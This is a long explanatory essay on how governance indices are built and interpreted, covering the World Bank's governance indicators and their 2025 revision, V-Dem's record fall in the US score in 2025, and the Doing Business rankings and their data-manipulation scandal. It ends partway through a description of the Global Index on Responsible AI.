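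That is too small to explain why Denmark scores above Haiti, but it could matter for the trend in a single country's score. The regressions in the reply compare different countries in the same year, so they do not test whether a country's score falls when its economy goes into recession. Readers need to know this to interpret a drop in a score between two editions.

### What the six indicators measure

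Critics have questioned whether the political stability and rule of law indicators measure the distinct qualities their names suggest. In the introduction to *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project: Answering the Critics*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007) report that a 2006 paper by Thomas described the WGI as an "elaborate untested hypothesis". Thomas objected that nobody had shown that the indicators have construct validity, meaning that they measure the concepts they are named after.

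In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, an early conference draft, Kurtz and Schrank note that the WGI first defined the rule of law as respect for the rules that govern relations between citizens and the state, while a later definition referred to contracts, police, courts and crime. Over roughly the same period, Italy's rule of law score fell from 0.97 for 1996 to 0.37 for 2006. Kurtz and Schrank ask whether Italy had changed that much or whether the new definition put more emphasis on formal institutions, which work less well in much of the country.

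The standard error for 2006 was 0.14, so the fall was significant by the Bank's rule unless the standard error for 1996 was above about 0.22. Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the fall could reflect a change in Italy or a change in the measure. The two definitions alone can't show which, because a new definition affects scores only if the items or sources change with it.

In their 2007 reply, Kaufmann and colleagues accept that definitions of governance will always be somewhat ambiguous, but they maintain that the six categories are coherent and can be distinguished in the data.

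In a 2010 article, Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack challenged this by asking whether there are really six indicators, one or none. According to Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), in *Response to*, Langbein and Knack tested two explanations for the strong correlations among the six. The first is that some aspects of governance cause others; for example, a lack of democratic accountability might lead to corruption. The second is that a single underlying quality of "good government" drives all six. Both explanations fitted the data well, and Langbein and Knack concluded that the indicators do not measure what they are supposed to measure.

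Kaufmann and colleagues reply that both tests rest on the same correlations, so both were bound to succeed. Education and earnings are also correlated, but nobody concludes that education statistics are worthless. Their reply answers the claim that high correlations make the indicators invalid, but it does not show that the six indicators measure six separate things.

The current method makes the indicators harder to separate because the World Bank now allows an item to count towards two of them. For example, the World Justice Project's rating of constraints on government powers counts towards both voice and accountability and the rule of law. If this rating falls, both scores fall, and a reader may mistake one organisation's judgment for two pieces of evidence.

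### A world average that could not move

Until 2024 the World Bank set the world average of each indicator to zero in every year. If regulation had improved equally everywhere, no country's score would have changed. A country that stood still while others improved would have lost points. Critics objected that this made the scores a poor basis for comparisons over time. They also pointed out that the sources change, and that a score may change only because an old mistake was corrected.

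Kaufmann and colleagues replied that there was little evidence of any worldwide trend, so fixing the average did no harm. They added that corrections of past errors are not systematic, and that the margins of error already show how imprecise the scores are.

The 2025 revision drops the fixed average. The Bank now estimates a world average μ for each year, and a country's score is

score = μ + Σ w × (rescaled rating − μ)

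Only the average of μ from 1996 to 2024 is zero. The Bank also now estimates a single α, β and σ² for each source over the whole period, instead of re-estimating them every year. A country's score therefore no longer changes because the Bank has revised its estimate of a source's precision, though it can still change when a source enters or drops out.

With the new model, Jiang and colleagues find significant worldwide improvements in regulatory quality and government effectiveness, so the earlier defence looks weaker for these two of the six indicators. They find no clear trend in the rule of law or control of corruption.

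Calling these trends "significant" overstates the evidence for them. To estimate the uncertainty of the world average, Jiang and colleagues repeatedly removed a random 10% of countries and recalculated the average. The resulting ranges are about a third as wide as those from the usual method, which draws a full-sized sample in which countries can repeat. They also warn that the world average can move because the mix of sources changes.

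### New sources and a test for political indicators

The Bank previously required sources to collect their own data on perceptions, cover several countries and publish regularly. It now also requires them to document their methods, and it excludes ratings produced by a single national government. That exclusion led it to remove the US State Department's *Trafficking in Persons Report* and a French development agency's database. It also removed a consultancy's corruption survey that was not designed for comparing countries. It replaced these sources with three household surveys: the Arab Barometer, the Asian Barometer and the Eurobarometer.

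A review of political indicators was more controversial in principle. The Bank kept an indicator only if its subject had a well-documented link to economic or development outcomes, was specific enough, and lay within a government's control. The Bank dropped 27 indicators that did not meet these criteria, but media freedom passed because research links it to lower corruption.

| Subject | Indicators removed | Reason |
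|---|---|---|
| Freedom of association and assembly | 15 | Weak or mixed evidence of economic effects |
| General political culture, such as satisfaction with democracy | 9 | Too broad or abstract |
| International conflict | 3 | Largely outside one government's control |

The Bank had set up an advisory committee of outside experts and Bank staff. Jiang and colleagues state that both this review and the new 0–100 scale came from the WGI team's broader work, not from the committee's deliberations.

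The removals are less complete than they appear in the table. Three of the items removed from voice and accountability still count towards political stability, including one on whether anyone has killed, imprisoned or threatened NGO employees. A rating of freedom of assembly and speech in African elections also remains.

Still, the test is a questionable way to choose measures of governance. Freedom of association may help other constraints last, because people who can organise can better defend a court or a newspaper. An economic test does not count this benefit. Using the test also makes the WGI less suitable for studying whether good governance causes growth, since the Bank chose some of the indicators partly because earlier research had found such effects.

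Jiang and colleagues defend removing the 27 indicators by reporting a correlation of 0.99 between the scores with and without them. Even with a correlation that high, a country's score can change noticeably. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, the differences between them have a standard deviation of about 0.14, nearly half the margin of error for a country with nine sources. The differences are likely to be largest where a government shuts down independent organisations but leaves elections and newspapers alone.

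### A fixed scale and a recalculated past

The old scores had no natural top or bottom. The Bank now also publishes scores from 0 to 100, using two imaginary countries as benchmarks. One receives the best possible rating from every source with global coverage, and the other receives the worst. The formula is

score out of 100 = 100 × (g − g(worst)) / (g(best) − g(worst))

where g is now the country's estimated score. The benchmarks are the same in every year, like the ends of the HDI's scales. The margins of error use the same conversion. If the benchmarks for an indicator were at −3 and 3, a margin of ±0.31 would become about ±5 points, and a country would have to move by more than 10 points to pass the Bank's test.

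A score of 100 means the top of the sources' own scales, so the scale is absolute only in a limited sense. The world average is in the low to mid 60s for political stability but no higher than about 50 for control of corruption. Jiang and colleagues conclude that corruption has the most room for improvement, but the gap could also arise because the source organisations mark corruption more harshly than the risk of unrest.

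The Bank applied all these changes to every year since 1996. This follows the OECD's advice and prevents an artificial jump in 2025, but scores in older research may no longer match the current data.

Jiang and colleagues compare the old and new scores for 2023 to show the effect of the revision. The revision did not alter the underlying ratings, so the differences come from method alone. They plot the differences in bar charts but give no average or maximum. For five of the six indicators, most of the difference came from which sources and items were used and how the items were assigned to indicators. For regulatory quality, the new model mattered more.

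Readers can calculate the shifts themselves using the code in *Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) Methodology Update Reproducibility Package*, by Loayza, Jiang and colleagues. The package also gives the location of the previous dataset, though the detailed ratings from commercial sources cost money. Comparing a 2023 score from the old edition with a 2024 score from the new one mixes a year of change in the country with a change of method. Taking both scores from the new edition avoids this. The Bank expects to keep the model's source parameters fixed until its next major update.

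## The United States in the V-Dem index: a large fall in one year

Most changes in the World Bank's indicators are too small to distinguish from error, but the US score in V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell sharply, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), this is the largest one-year drop in a US record that goes back to 1789.

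The index comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with limits on government. Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* (2026) lists these limits as civil liberties, the rule of law, independent courts and checks on the executive. Nobody amended the US Constitution in 2025, so the fall could reflect either a lasting loss of limits on government or the conduct of one administration.

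### From experts' answers to a score

V-Dem tries to find at least five experts to answer each question about a country, at least three of them citizens or permanent residents. Most questions have answers from 0 to 4. On political killings, for example, 0 means the state kills its opponents systematically and 4 means it never kills them. Where V-Dem has data on both written rules and practice, its indices rely mainly on practice (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*).

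One expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly". Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how V-Dem adjusts for this. The model assumes that each expert perceives a country's true level with some error and then compares it with personal thresholds:

probability of answer k = F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

Here z is the true level, τₖ is the highest level at which this expert still answers k, σ is the typical size of the expert's errors, and F is a cumulative distribution function, such as that of the normal curve. If z is 0.5 and neither expert makes an error, a strict expert who requires 0.8 before answering 3 answers 2, while a lenient expert who requires only 0.2 answers 3. The model can attribute both answers to the same z. Experts with a smaller σ have more influence on the result.

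To estimate the thresholds, V-Dem needs experts on different countries to rate some of the same cases. About 12% of the experts also rate a second country, and V-Dem asks every expert to rate invented cases.

The model keeps each expert's thresholds the same in every year. It can therefore correct for an expert who has always been strict, but if all the experts on a country become stricter in the same year, it will record the change as a fall in z.

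Pemstein and colleagues also tried tying each year's score to the previous year's. They rejected this approach because Germany's high post-war scores pulled up its scores for political killings during the Holocaust. V-Dem scores can therefore change sharply from one year to the next, whereas the World Bank's method smooths sudden changes.

V-Dem then combines the indicators. According to WeSIS's *Liberal democracy index*, an entry in a University of Bremen database, 14 indicators cover equality before the law and individual liberty, five cover judicial constraints on the executive and four cover legislative constraints. The average of these three groups is the liberal component, L. The Electoral Democracy Index, E, covers elections, voting rights, freedom of expression and freedom of association. The final formula is

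score = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The first two terms let strength in one part offset weakness in the other, and the third limits this. V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an E of 0.5 and a perfect L scores 0.5. For the United States in 2025, E was 0.74 and L was 0.75, so the score is about 0.575. V-Dem repeats the calculation with 900 sets of plausible values and publishes the median and an interval that has a 68% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

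### The US score since 2015

Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares V-Dem's scores with those of Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Freedom House (0–100) | 90 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 81 |
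| EIU (0–10) | 8.05 | 7.98 | 7.98 | 7.92 | 7.85 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

V-Dem's scores broadly follow the presidency. They fell in Donald Trump's first term, rose under Joe Biden and fell again when Trump returned. But the match is imperfect. Nord and colleagues describe a fall from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first presidency, but 0.85 is the score for 2015, before his election. The score also fell in 2024, while Biden was still in office, which Nord and colleagues think was probably a response to campaign events such as Trump's threats to cancel broadcasters' licences.

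The report gives a standard deviation of 0.054 for the 2025 score, so the 68% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.62. V-Dem Institute's *V-Dem Methodology* treats a change between two years as more than measurement error if their intervals do not overlap. If the earlier US scores were about as precise, the interval for 2024 was roughly 0.70 to 0.80, and the fall in 2025 easily passes this test. Neither the rise from 0.73 to 0.79 between 2020 and 2023 nor the fall between 2016 and 2017 passes.

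This rule is easier to pass than the World Bank's, which uses 90% ranges. But the 2025 fall of 0.18 would also pass a stricter, direct test at the 95% level, which requires a change of about 0.15 if the errors in the two years are independent.

The fall in rank, from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, is much less precise. The United States would have ranked about 42nd if its score had been one standard deviation higher, and about 60th if it had been one standard deviation lower.

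Readers should compare V-Dem scores only within one edition, as with the World Bank's indicators. One reason is that V-Dem's experts join, leave and revise their past answers, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Download the data* (2026).

### Which components fell

| Component | Earlier score | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
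| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |

Legislative constraints fell the most. Between 2023 and 2025, the rating for oversight of the executive dropped from 3.2 to 1.4 out of 4, and the rating for whether Congress investigates in practice dropped from 3.7 to 2.3. Scores for the quality of elections did not change, because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years. The 2025 index still uses the experts' judgment of the 2024 elections.

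Freedom of expression contributed about as much to the fall as checks and balances, which Nord and colleagues emphasize most. Freedom of expression enters the formula through E, which fell from 0.84 to 0.74. The published 2024 scores imply that L was about 0.89 that year. The 2025 score would have been about 0.66 if only L had fallen and about 0.65 if only E had.

Nord and colleagues cite many events from 2025:

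- Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters.
- The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved.
- Trump dismissed the inspectors general, who act as internal watchdogs, at 17 or more agencies.
- He pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.
- He sued *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* over their reporting.

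These explanations come from the report, not from the experts. Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, points out that V-Dem's experts do not record the facts behind their scores. She proposes that language models prepare background information with references for the experts to check, which would let readers trace a fall to particular events.

### A loss of constraint or the conduct of one administration

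The loss of constraint may be real, because a president is as free under a legislature that never uses its powers as under one that has none. Some of the changes may also outlast the administration. More than 300,000 federal employees left the government in 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has barred lower federal courts from issuing nationwide injunctions, which judges had used to block presidential orders. Unless Congress or the Court reverses the ruling, it will help future presidents too.

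On the other reading, one president and his party behaved differently under the same rules. Congress can still investigate the executive and refuse to fund it. The component that fell furthest depends heavily on whether the majority in Congress wants to use these powers, and in 2025 the president's party controlled both chambers. The courts continued to rule against Trump. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down his tariffs, although he then imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law.

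The 2025 score is compatible with both readings, because experts rate how far Congress checks the president, not why it has stopped. Evidence from the next few years could show which is right. If the ratings for oversight recover quickly once the opposition controls a chamber of Congress, the power to investigate was intact. V-Dem's next edition, due in March 2027, covers 2026, so it will not show the effect of the Congress elected in the November 2026 midterms, which sits from January 2027. It will, however, include the first new scores for the quality of US elections since 2024.

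A recovery would not show that the constraint is durable. It might work only when the opposition controls part of Congress. France's Polity score, for example, rose when Mitterrand faced an opposition majority in parliament. The next president will provide a stronger test. If a successor from the other party also redirects money approved by Congress and dismisses inspectors general, the loss of the constraint will have outlasted one administration, even if the Constitution has not changed.

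### Poland after 2023

Poland has already had such a change of government. Its V-Dem scores declined from 2015 under the Law and Justice party, until a coalition led by Donald Tusk won power in the 2023 election. Poland's liberal democracy score rose from about 0.41 in 2022 to 0.64 in 2025. Ratings for the independence of the high court, the executive's respect for the constitution and freedom from media censorship all improved.

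Such a fast rise suggests that much of the decline depended on who governed. But Poland remains below its 2015 level, and Nord and colleagues report that some of the previous government's legacy has been hard to undo. Both readings were partly right in Poland, and nobody could have told from the 2022 score alone which losses would last. Law and Justice had eight years to entrench its changes, so Poland is an imperfect guide to what might follow a shorter decline.

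The recovery could also be temporary. Zambia elected a new government in 2021, and V-Dem classified the country as a democracy again in 2022. The new government then put pressure on media and other freedoms, and by 2025 V-Dem again classified the country as an autocracy.

Nord and colleagues estimate that countries have reversed roughly 70% of the declines in the current worldwide wave. This is some reason to expect a US recovery, but they also count incomplete reversals, such as Poland's.

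### Whether experts overstate democratic decline

Both readings assume that the experts judged events accurately. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, questioned whether expert scores reliably measure worldwide trends. They collected indicators that require little judgment, such as governing parties' election results, which should improve if rulers everywhere were tilting elections in their favour. They found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade, although expert-based indices showed one. Their evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail since the early 2000s but fewer killed.

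One possible explanation is that experts had become harsher as talk of democratic decline spread. Another is that leaders had turned to subtler methods that are hard to count. Little and Meng say they cannot rule out a major decline through such methods, but they do not think the existing evidence justifies claiming one.

V-Dem researchers replied that the answer depends on how one defines democracy and that objective indicators leave out much of it. The objection is fair, since a government can intimidate newspapers or ignore its parliament without changing the next election result. Little and Meng responded in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that none of their critics disputed their central finding that electoral competition had not declined.

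Weitzel, John Gerring, Daniel Pemstein and Svend-Erik Skaaning tried to test for bias directly in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. The last three also work on V-Dem. The four predicted experts' scores from observable facts, so a change in the experts' mood could not by itself produce a decline in the predictions. They still found a global decline, but it began later and was smaller than in some of the original indices, which gives some support to both sides.

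Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators partly share the concern about exaggeration. In a commentary printed in the *Democracy Report*, they defend the data but criticise the report for inflated language and too little attention to uncertainty. They note that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their liberal democracy score in 2025, and that the world average fell only from 0.374 to 0.372. They still call the US fall "the big story" of the year.

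A shift in standards among experts on the United States could explain part of the US fall, and V-Dem's model would not detect it. A worldwide shift cannot explain the fall, because the world average hardly moved. V-Dem has tested whether experts' backgrounds and opinions predict their ratings. The only consistent pattern was that experts rate their own country more harshly. But a test across all countries could easily miss a reaction to one president shared by experts on the United States.

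The countable events in the report, such as the dismissals of inspectors general, are good evidence that limits on the president weakened, but they cannot show whether the right score is 0.57 or 0.65. Little and Meng's electoral indicators add little for 2025, because the United States held no national election that year. The 2026 midterms provide new evidence on electoral competition, but little on how well Congress supervised the president in 2025.

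### How other ratings compare

Freedom House and the EIU also lowered the US score in 2025, but by only 3% and 2% of their scales, compared with 18% for V-Dem. The EIU's score includes political participation and political culture, so limits on the president probably count for less in it than in V-Dem's. The three organisations also disagree about the Biden years. Between 2020 and 2023, V-Dem's score rose, Freedom House's stayed at 83 and the EIU's fell slightly, so the rise in V-Dem's score may be partly due to its method or to measurement error.

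Polity's assessment of the United States was harsher than V-Dem's and came earlier. According to Pew Research Center, Polity lowered the country's score from +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020. In January 2025, the month Trump returned to office, Polity's publisher declared that the United States was no longer a democracy, but V-Dem still classified it as an electoral democracy at the end of that year.

Bright Line Watch asks political scientists to rate countries from 0 (a dictatorship) to 100 (an ideal democracy). *Experts now rate the U.S. as a "mixed" or "illiberal" democracy* reports a US rating of 54, which looks very close to V-Dem's 0.57.

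| | Bright Line Watch | V-Dem, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 88 | 0.74 |
| Great Britain | 83 | 0.69 |
| Mexico | 60 | 0.22 |
| United States | 54 | 0.57 |
| Israel | 49 | 0.59 |

The ratings for the other countries date from April 2025. The two sources differ so much on Mexico that their agreement on the United States may be partly a coincidence. The sources are also not fully independent, because most of V-Dem's experts are academics. If political scientists as a group overreacted to Trump's second term, both scores would be too low.

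## Doing Business: rankings that moved with method, pressure and rules on paper

V-Dem's model cannot detect when all the experts on a country become harsher at once. An index can avoid this problem by scoring the law itself, as the World Bank did in *Doing Business*, a yearly report on the rules that small and medium-sized companies face when they open, build, borrow, pay taxes or close. According to the World Bank, the report covered 133 economies in its first edition, in 2003, and 190 in its last, in 2019. The Bank ended it in 2021, after its staff altered data for four countries.

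### How the index scored the law

The Bank asked lawyers, notaries and other experts what the law required in a standard case, such as building a warehouse. The experts counted the procedures and estimated how long they should take and how much they should cost. The Bank also used checklists of legal provisions, such as the rights of lenders.

*On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators* (Morck and Shou, 2018), an outside audit for the Bank, explains that the Bank turned answers into scores using the min-max method with fixed ends, scoring the best value 100 and the worst 0.

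An invented country, Estria, would get these scores for starting a business:

| | Best | Worst | Estria | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 1 | 18 | 8 | 59 |
| Days | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Cost, % of income per head | 0 | 200 | 10 | 95 |
| Minimum capital, % of income per head | 0 | 400 | 0 | 100 |

The average is 84. If Estria removes two procedures by merging some forms, its score for this topic rises by three points. The overall score averaged ten topics, so Estria's rises by 0.3 points. Even a small change could affect a country's rank because many countries had similar scores. In China's case, a change of nearly one point shifted its rank by seven places.

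Sandefur and Wadhwa object in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* that the index counted the costs of regulation but none of its benefits. By 2018 this was overstated, because the checklists also rewarded building inspections and shareholder protections. But the index mostly measured burdens on companies and contained little about constraints on rulers.

### Chile's fall from 34th to 55th

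Chile ranked 34th in the 2014 edition. In the next four editions it ranked 41st, 48th, 57th and 55th, according to BusinessLIVE (2018). The socialist Michelle Bachelet was president for most of this period. Pulse describes Chile's rank since 2006 as improving under the conservative Sebastián Piñera and worsening under Bachelet.

In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile and blamed changes in method. Zumbrun and Talley (2018) reported in *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced its Own Competitiveness Rankings* that he promised to recalculate at least four years of rankings. He also suggested that staff might have had political motives, but four days later he wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulation. In its *Statement January 13, 2018* (2018), the World Bank said the indicators were not subject to political influence because they were hard data,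 such as tax rates and legislation.

In *Doing Business*, a post on his own site, Romer recalculated the rankings using only the variables available in all five editions. Chile fell five places in his ranking, compared with 21 in the published one. He warned against reading much into single years. Between the last two editions, Chile rose in the published ranking and fell in his, although neither ranking changed its method in that period.

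The audit gives figures for a closer look, because the Bank scored an edition twice whenever it was about to change the method.

| Edition | Chile, original method | Chile, next edition's method | Average economy, original method | Average economy, next edition's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 72.8 | 71.8 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| 2015 | 71.9 | 70.9 | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| 2016 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 60.5 | 60.2 |

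Chile's two scores in each row differ because the method changed, which lowered its score by up to a point each time. Comparisons between editions scored by the same method show that Chile's rules became slightly easier on business while its published score fell. On that basis, Chile gained 0.1 points between the 2014 and 2015 editions (71.8 to 71.9) and 0.3 between 2015 and 2016 (70.9 to 71.2).

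The timing also makes Bachelet's policies an unlikely cause of the first drop. The 2015 edition, in which Chile fell seven places, describes conditions on 1 June 2014, less than three months after she took office.

Chile fell partly because other countries were reforming faster. With the method held constant, the average economy gained 0.8 points and then 0.5. Changes in the method lowered Chile's score by only about 0.4 points more than the average economy's, and Morck and Shou conclude that the changes did not single Chile out.

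But a country's rank depends on the countries with similar scores, and the average economy scored about ten points below Chile. A new method that raised the scores of countries just below Chile could lower its rank by many places without much changing the gap between Chile and the average. Romer's result suggests that something like this happened, though the audit did not compare Chile with countries that had similar scores.

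Morck and Shou also traced the scores of Chile and 12 other economies to the original questionnaires for the 2015 to 2017 editions and found no manipulation. This check could not show why the Bank chose one method over another. Sandefur and Wadhwa doubt that anyone set out to harm Bachelet, but point out that staff introducing a new measure must have had some idea how it would affect countries' scores.

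India's rank, by contrast, rose from 130th to 100th in the 2018 edition, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented himself abroad as a reformer. The Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India’s Rise* (2018) puts the rise at only five places after adjusting for changes of method. The title is misleading, because the Bank made no major change of method that year and the article gives more weight to newly added countries and closely bunched scores. Either way, the 30-place rise was poor evidence of a large change in Indian law.

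### Altered data in the 2018 and 2020 editions

Morck and Shou thought the Bank's several layers of review made manipulation "exceedingly improbable". Eight months before they finished their audit, staff had altered China's data in the 2018 edition, which the audit did not cover. The fullest account is *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, by Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers at WilmerHale, the firm the Bank had hired to investigate.

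China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained to the Bank's leaders that this did not reflect their reforms. The draft of the next edition put China 85th. Its score had improved, but countries ranked near it had improved more. The Bank was negotiating a capital increase at the time and needed the support of large shareholders such as China. According to Machen and colleagues, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and then its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed staff to find a way to raise China's rank.

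| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the data as collected | 85th |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70th, but Georgieva rejected it for political reasons |
| Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average | Staff rejected it because other countries would also rise |
| Change three data points | 78th, the published rank |

For the last option, staff looked for answers they could plausibly defend. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, which they had at first given only part of the possible credit. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had a similar law, so staff could give China more credit without changing any other country's score. The Bank had called its data "hard", but scoring a legal checklist still requires someone to decide what a law does.

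Staff changed the data of three more countries in the 2020 edition. Jordan led the draft list of countries that had improved the most. Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who by then ran the department that produced it, told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from first place. When a check confirmed Jordan's data, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. One of the changes concerned value added tax, so staff also adjusted the data of the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax, though its rank stayed the same. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points because Djankov had the team leave out reforms on three topics.

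The people involved dispute much of this. Niepelt reports in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* that Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition, but Machen and colleagues found emails and building access records that contradicted him. They found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes, and Kim suggested that his aides might have misread his interest in China's rank.

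Djankov's treatment of Azerbaijan is easier to defend. He suspected that its government had influenced the experts who supplied the data, although the team's check confirmed most of the reforms. He cited an unwritten rule, unknown to some of his colleagues, that let staff hold back suspicious reforms. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff believed this broke the Bank's policy, but none could produce a written rule against it. Without written rules, outsiders cannot tell whether a correction is sound or manipulated.

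The Bank also sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, on improving their business rules. Most employees the investigators interviewed saw this as a conflict of interest, since a better rank made the advice look effective.

Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the Bank suspended the next edition. On 16 September 2021, it released the investigation and discontinued Doing Business in a statement that began with the need for trust in its research (World Bank, 2021).

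### Reforms aimed at the ranking

Until 2005 the World Bank published the Doing Business data without an overall ranking. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes a 2005 Bank staff paper, which argued that a single rank creates pressure to reform because politicians and journalists easily understand it. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced that he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010.

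Doshi and colleagues found that governments reformed faster once the Bank publicised the rankings. This correlation alone is weak evidence that the rankings caused the reforms, because deregulation was popular in the same years. An experiment and a case study strengthen the evidence. In the experiment, the rankings changed how professional investors judged investment opportunities, which gave governments a reason to care about their rank. The case study describes an effort across several Indian ministries to move up the ranking. Morck and Shou add that Modi ordered faster reforms after India ranked low, and that Rwanda designed reforms in 2018 explicitly to improve its standing.

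A reform that a government adopts to raise its rank may still help companies and may last, which is why Morck and Shou welcome the competition for rank. But a government chasing a higher rank will prefer changes that the index counts, and these are mostly changes to legal requirements.

### Rules on paper and what companies reported

The Bank also ran Enterprise Surveys, which ask managers how long procedures took in practice. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared these surveys with Doing Business on three broadly similar measures and concluded that the Doing Business times did not summarise companies' experience "even modestly well". The median time for a construction permit was 177 days in Doing Business and 30 days in the surveys, according to LIRNEasia's summary of the paper (2015). Part of this gap may be because real projects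 differ from the standard warehouse used in Doing Business.

The World Bank's *Deals vs Rules Capturing Regulatory Burdens* found that, in most countries, some companies cleared goods through customs in a couple of days while others waited for weeks. This spread was considerably larger than the difference between national averages. Formal and actual times matched fairly well where the law required little but had almost no connection where it required a lot. Bribes were more common where the gap between formal and actual times was larger.

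Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett therefore say that such regulations leave room for "deals" between companies and officials. A deal can be quick and cheap, but it offers little protection if the official leaves or wants more money. A Doing Business score would not measure that risk. It would rise if the government shortened a procedure, even one that favoured companies already skipped. Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett note that changing a rule nobody applies may have little effect, though it could still reduce some costs.

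### What Business Ready changed

The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for three pillars: the quality of regulations, public services for companies, and how efficiently things work in practice. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, experts supply the data for the first two, while the third relies mainly on the Enterprise Surveys. Lawder's Reuters article, *World Bank launches new business climate survey*, reported that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore took the top spots in the three pillars.

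Scoring rules and practice separately shows the gap between them. Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* reports that, across the 101 economies in the 2025 edition, the average score for efficiency in practice was 10% lower than the average for regulations. Because the two pillars contain different items, a single country's gap is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't measure how often officials break the rules.

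The surveys are slow. The World Bank took from 2023 to 2026 to complete one worldwide round covering 164 economies, so a yearly score can rest on answers several years old. The method is also still changing. The Bank's *Business Ready 2025* describes itself as an interim edition in a rollout lasting until 2026, and each edition has had its own handbook. Until the Bank rescores the early editions with a settled method, a country's movement between them will be as hard to interpret as Chile's was.

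Morck and Shou had proposed adding a second, stable index to Doing Business, built only from components that had never changed. Separate indicators would cover new concerns, such as equal treatment of women, leaving the old indicators unaltered. The stable index would be narrower, because the Bank had rewritten its questions on foreign trade so thoroughly that the index would have to omit them.

A stable index of legal requirements has a clear advantage over expert ratings such as V-Dem's, because experts' general opinion of a president can do little to affect a count of procedures, and anyone who doubts a change in the score can look up the law behind it. But a law receives full credit even if officials ignore it or the next parliament will repeal it. The same is true in AI indices that score policy documents, such as the Global Index on Responsible AI.

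## The Global Index on Responsible AI: how 135 countries are scored

The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries and territories on how well their governments protect people's rights and safety as AI spreads. It does not assess AI companies. Like Doing Business, it relies on local experts who look up what a country's laws and policies contain. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation based in South Africa, publishes the index and planned to launch the second edition in July 2026, alongside a United Nations meeting on AI.

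The first edition covered 138 countries and the period from November 2021 to November 2023, according to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). The second covers 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the index's researchers assessed 376 policy documents, from binding laws to voluntary guidelines, and 828 government initiatives, such as training programmes and oversight bodies. The researchers had to support their answers with public sources, and the publisher puts the evidence online, so outsiders can check these scores much more easily than V-Dem's expert ratings.

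### From 38 indicators to one score

The index sorts 37 of its 38 indicators into three groups, called pillars.

| Pillar | Weight | Indicators | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 60% | 17 | Policy documents and government initiatives on subjects such as children's rights |
| Civil society engagement | 10% | 5 | Work on AI by independent groups, and their access to policymaking |
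| Enabling conditions | 30% | 15 | Existing statistics and indices on general conditions, such as the rule of law |

The same 37 indicators also fall into five dimensions by subject: inclusion, ethics and the environment, work and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. In each dimension, the indicators of each pillar have a simple average between 0 and 100. If these averages are P for policy, C for civil society and E for enabling conditions, the dimension's score is

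0.6P + 0.1C + 0.3E

A country's score is the average of its five dimension scores. The last indicator, harmful uses of AI by the government, can then reduce that average by up to 10%.

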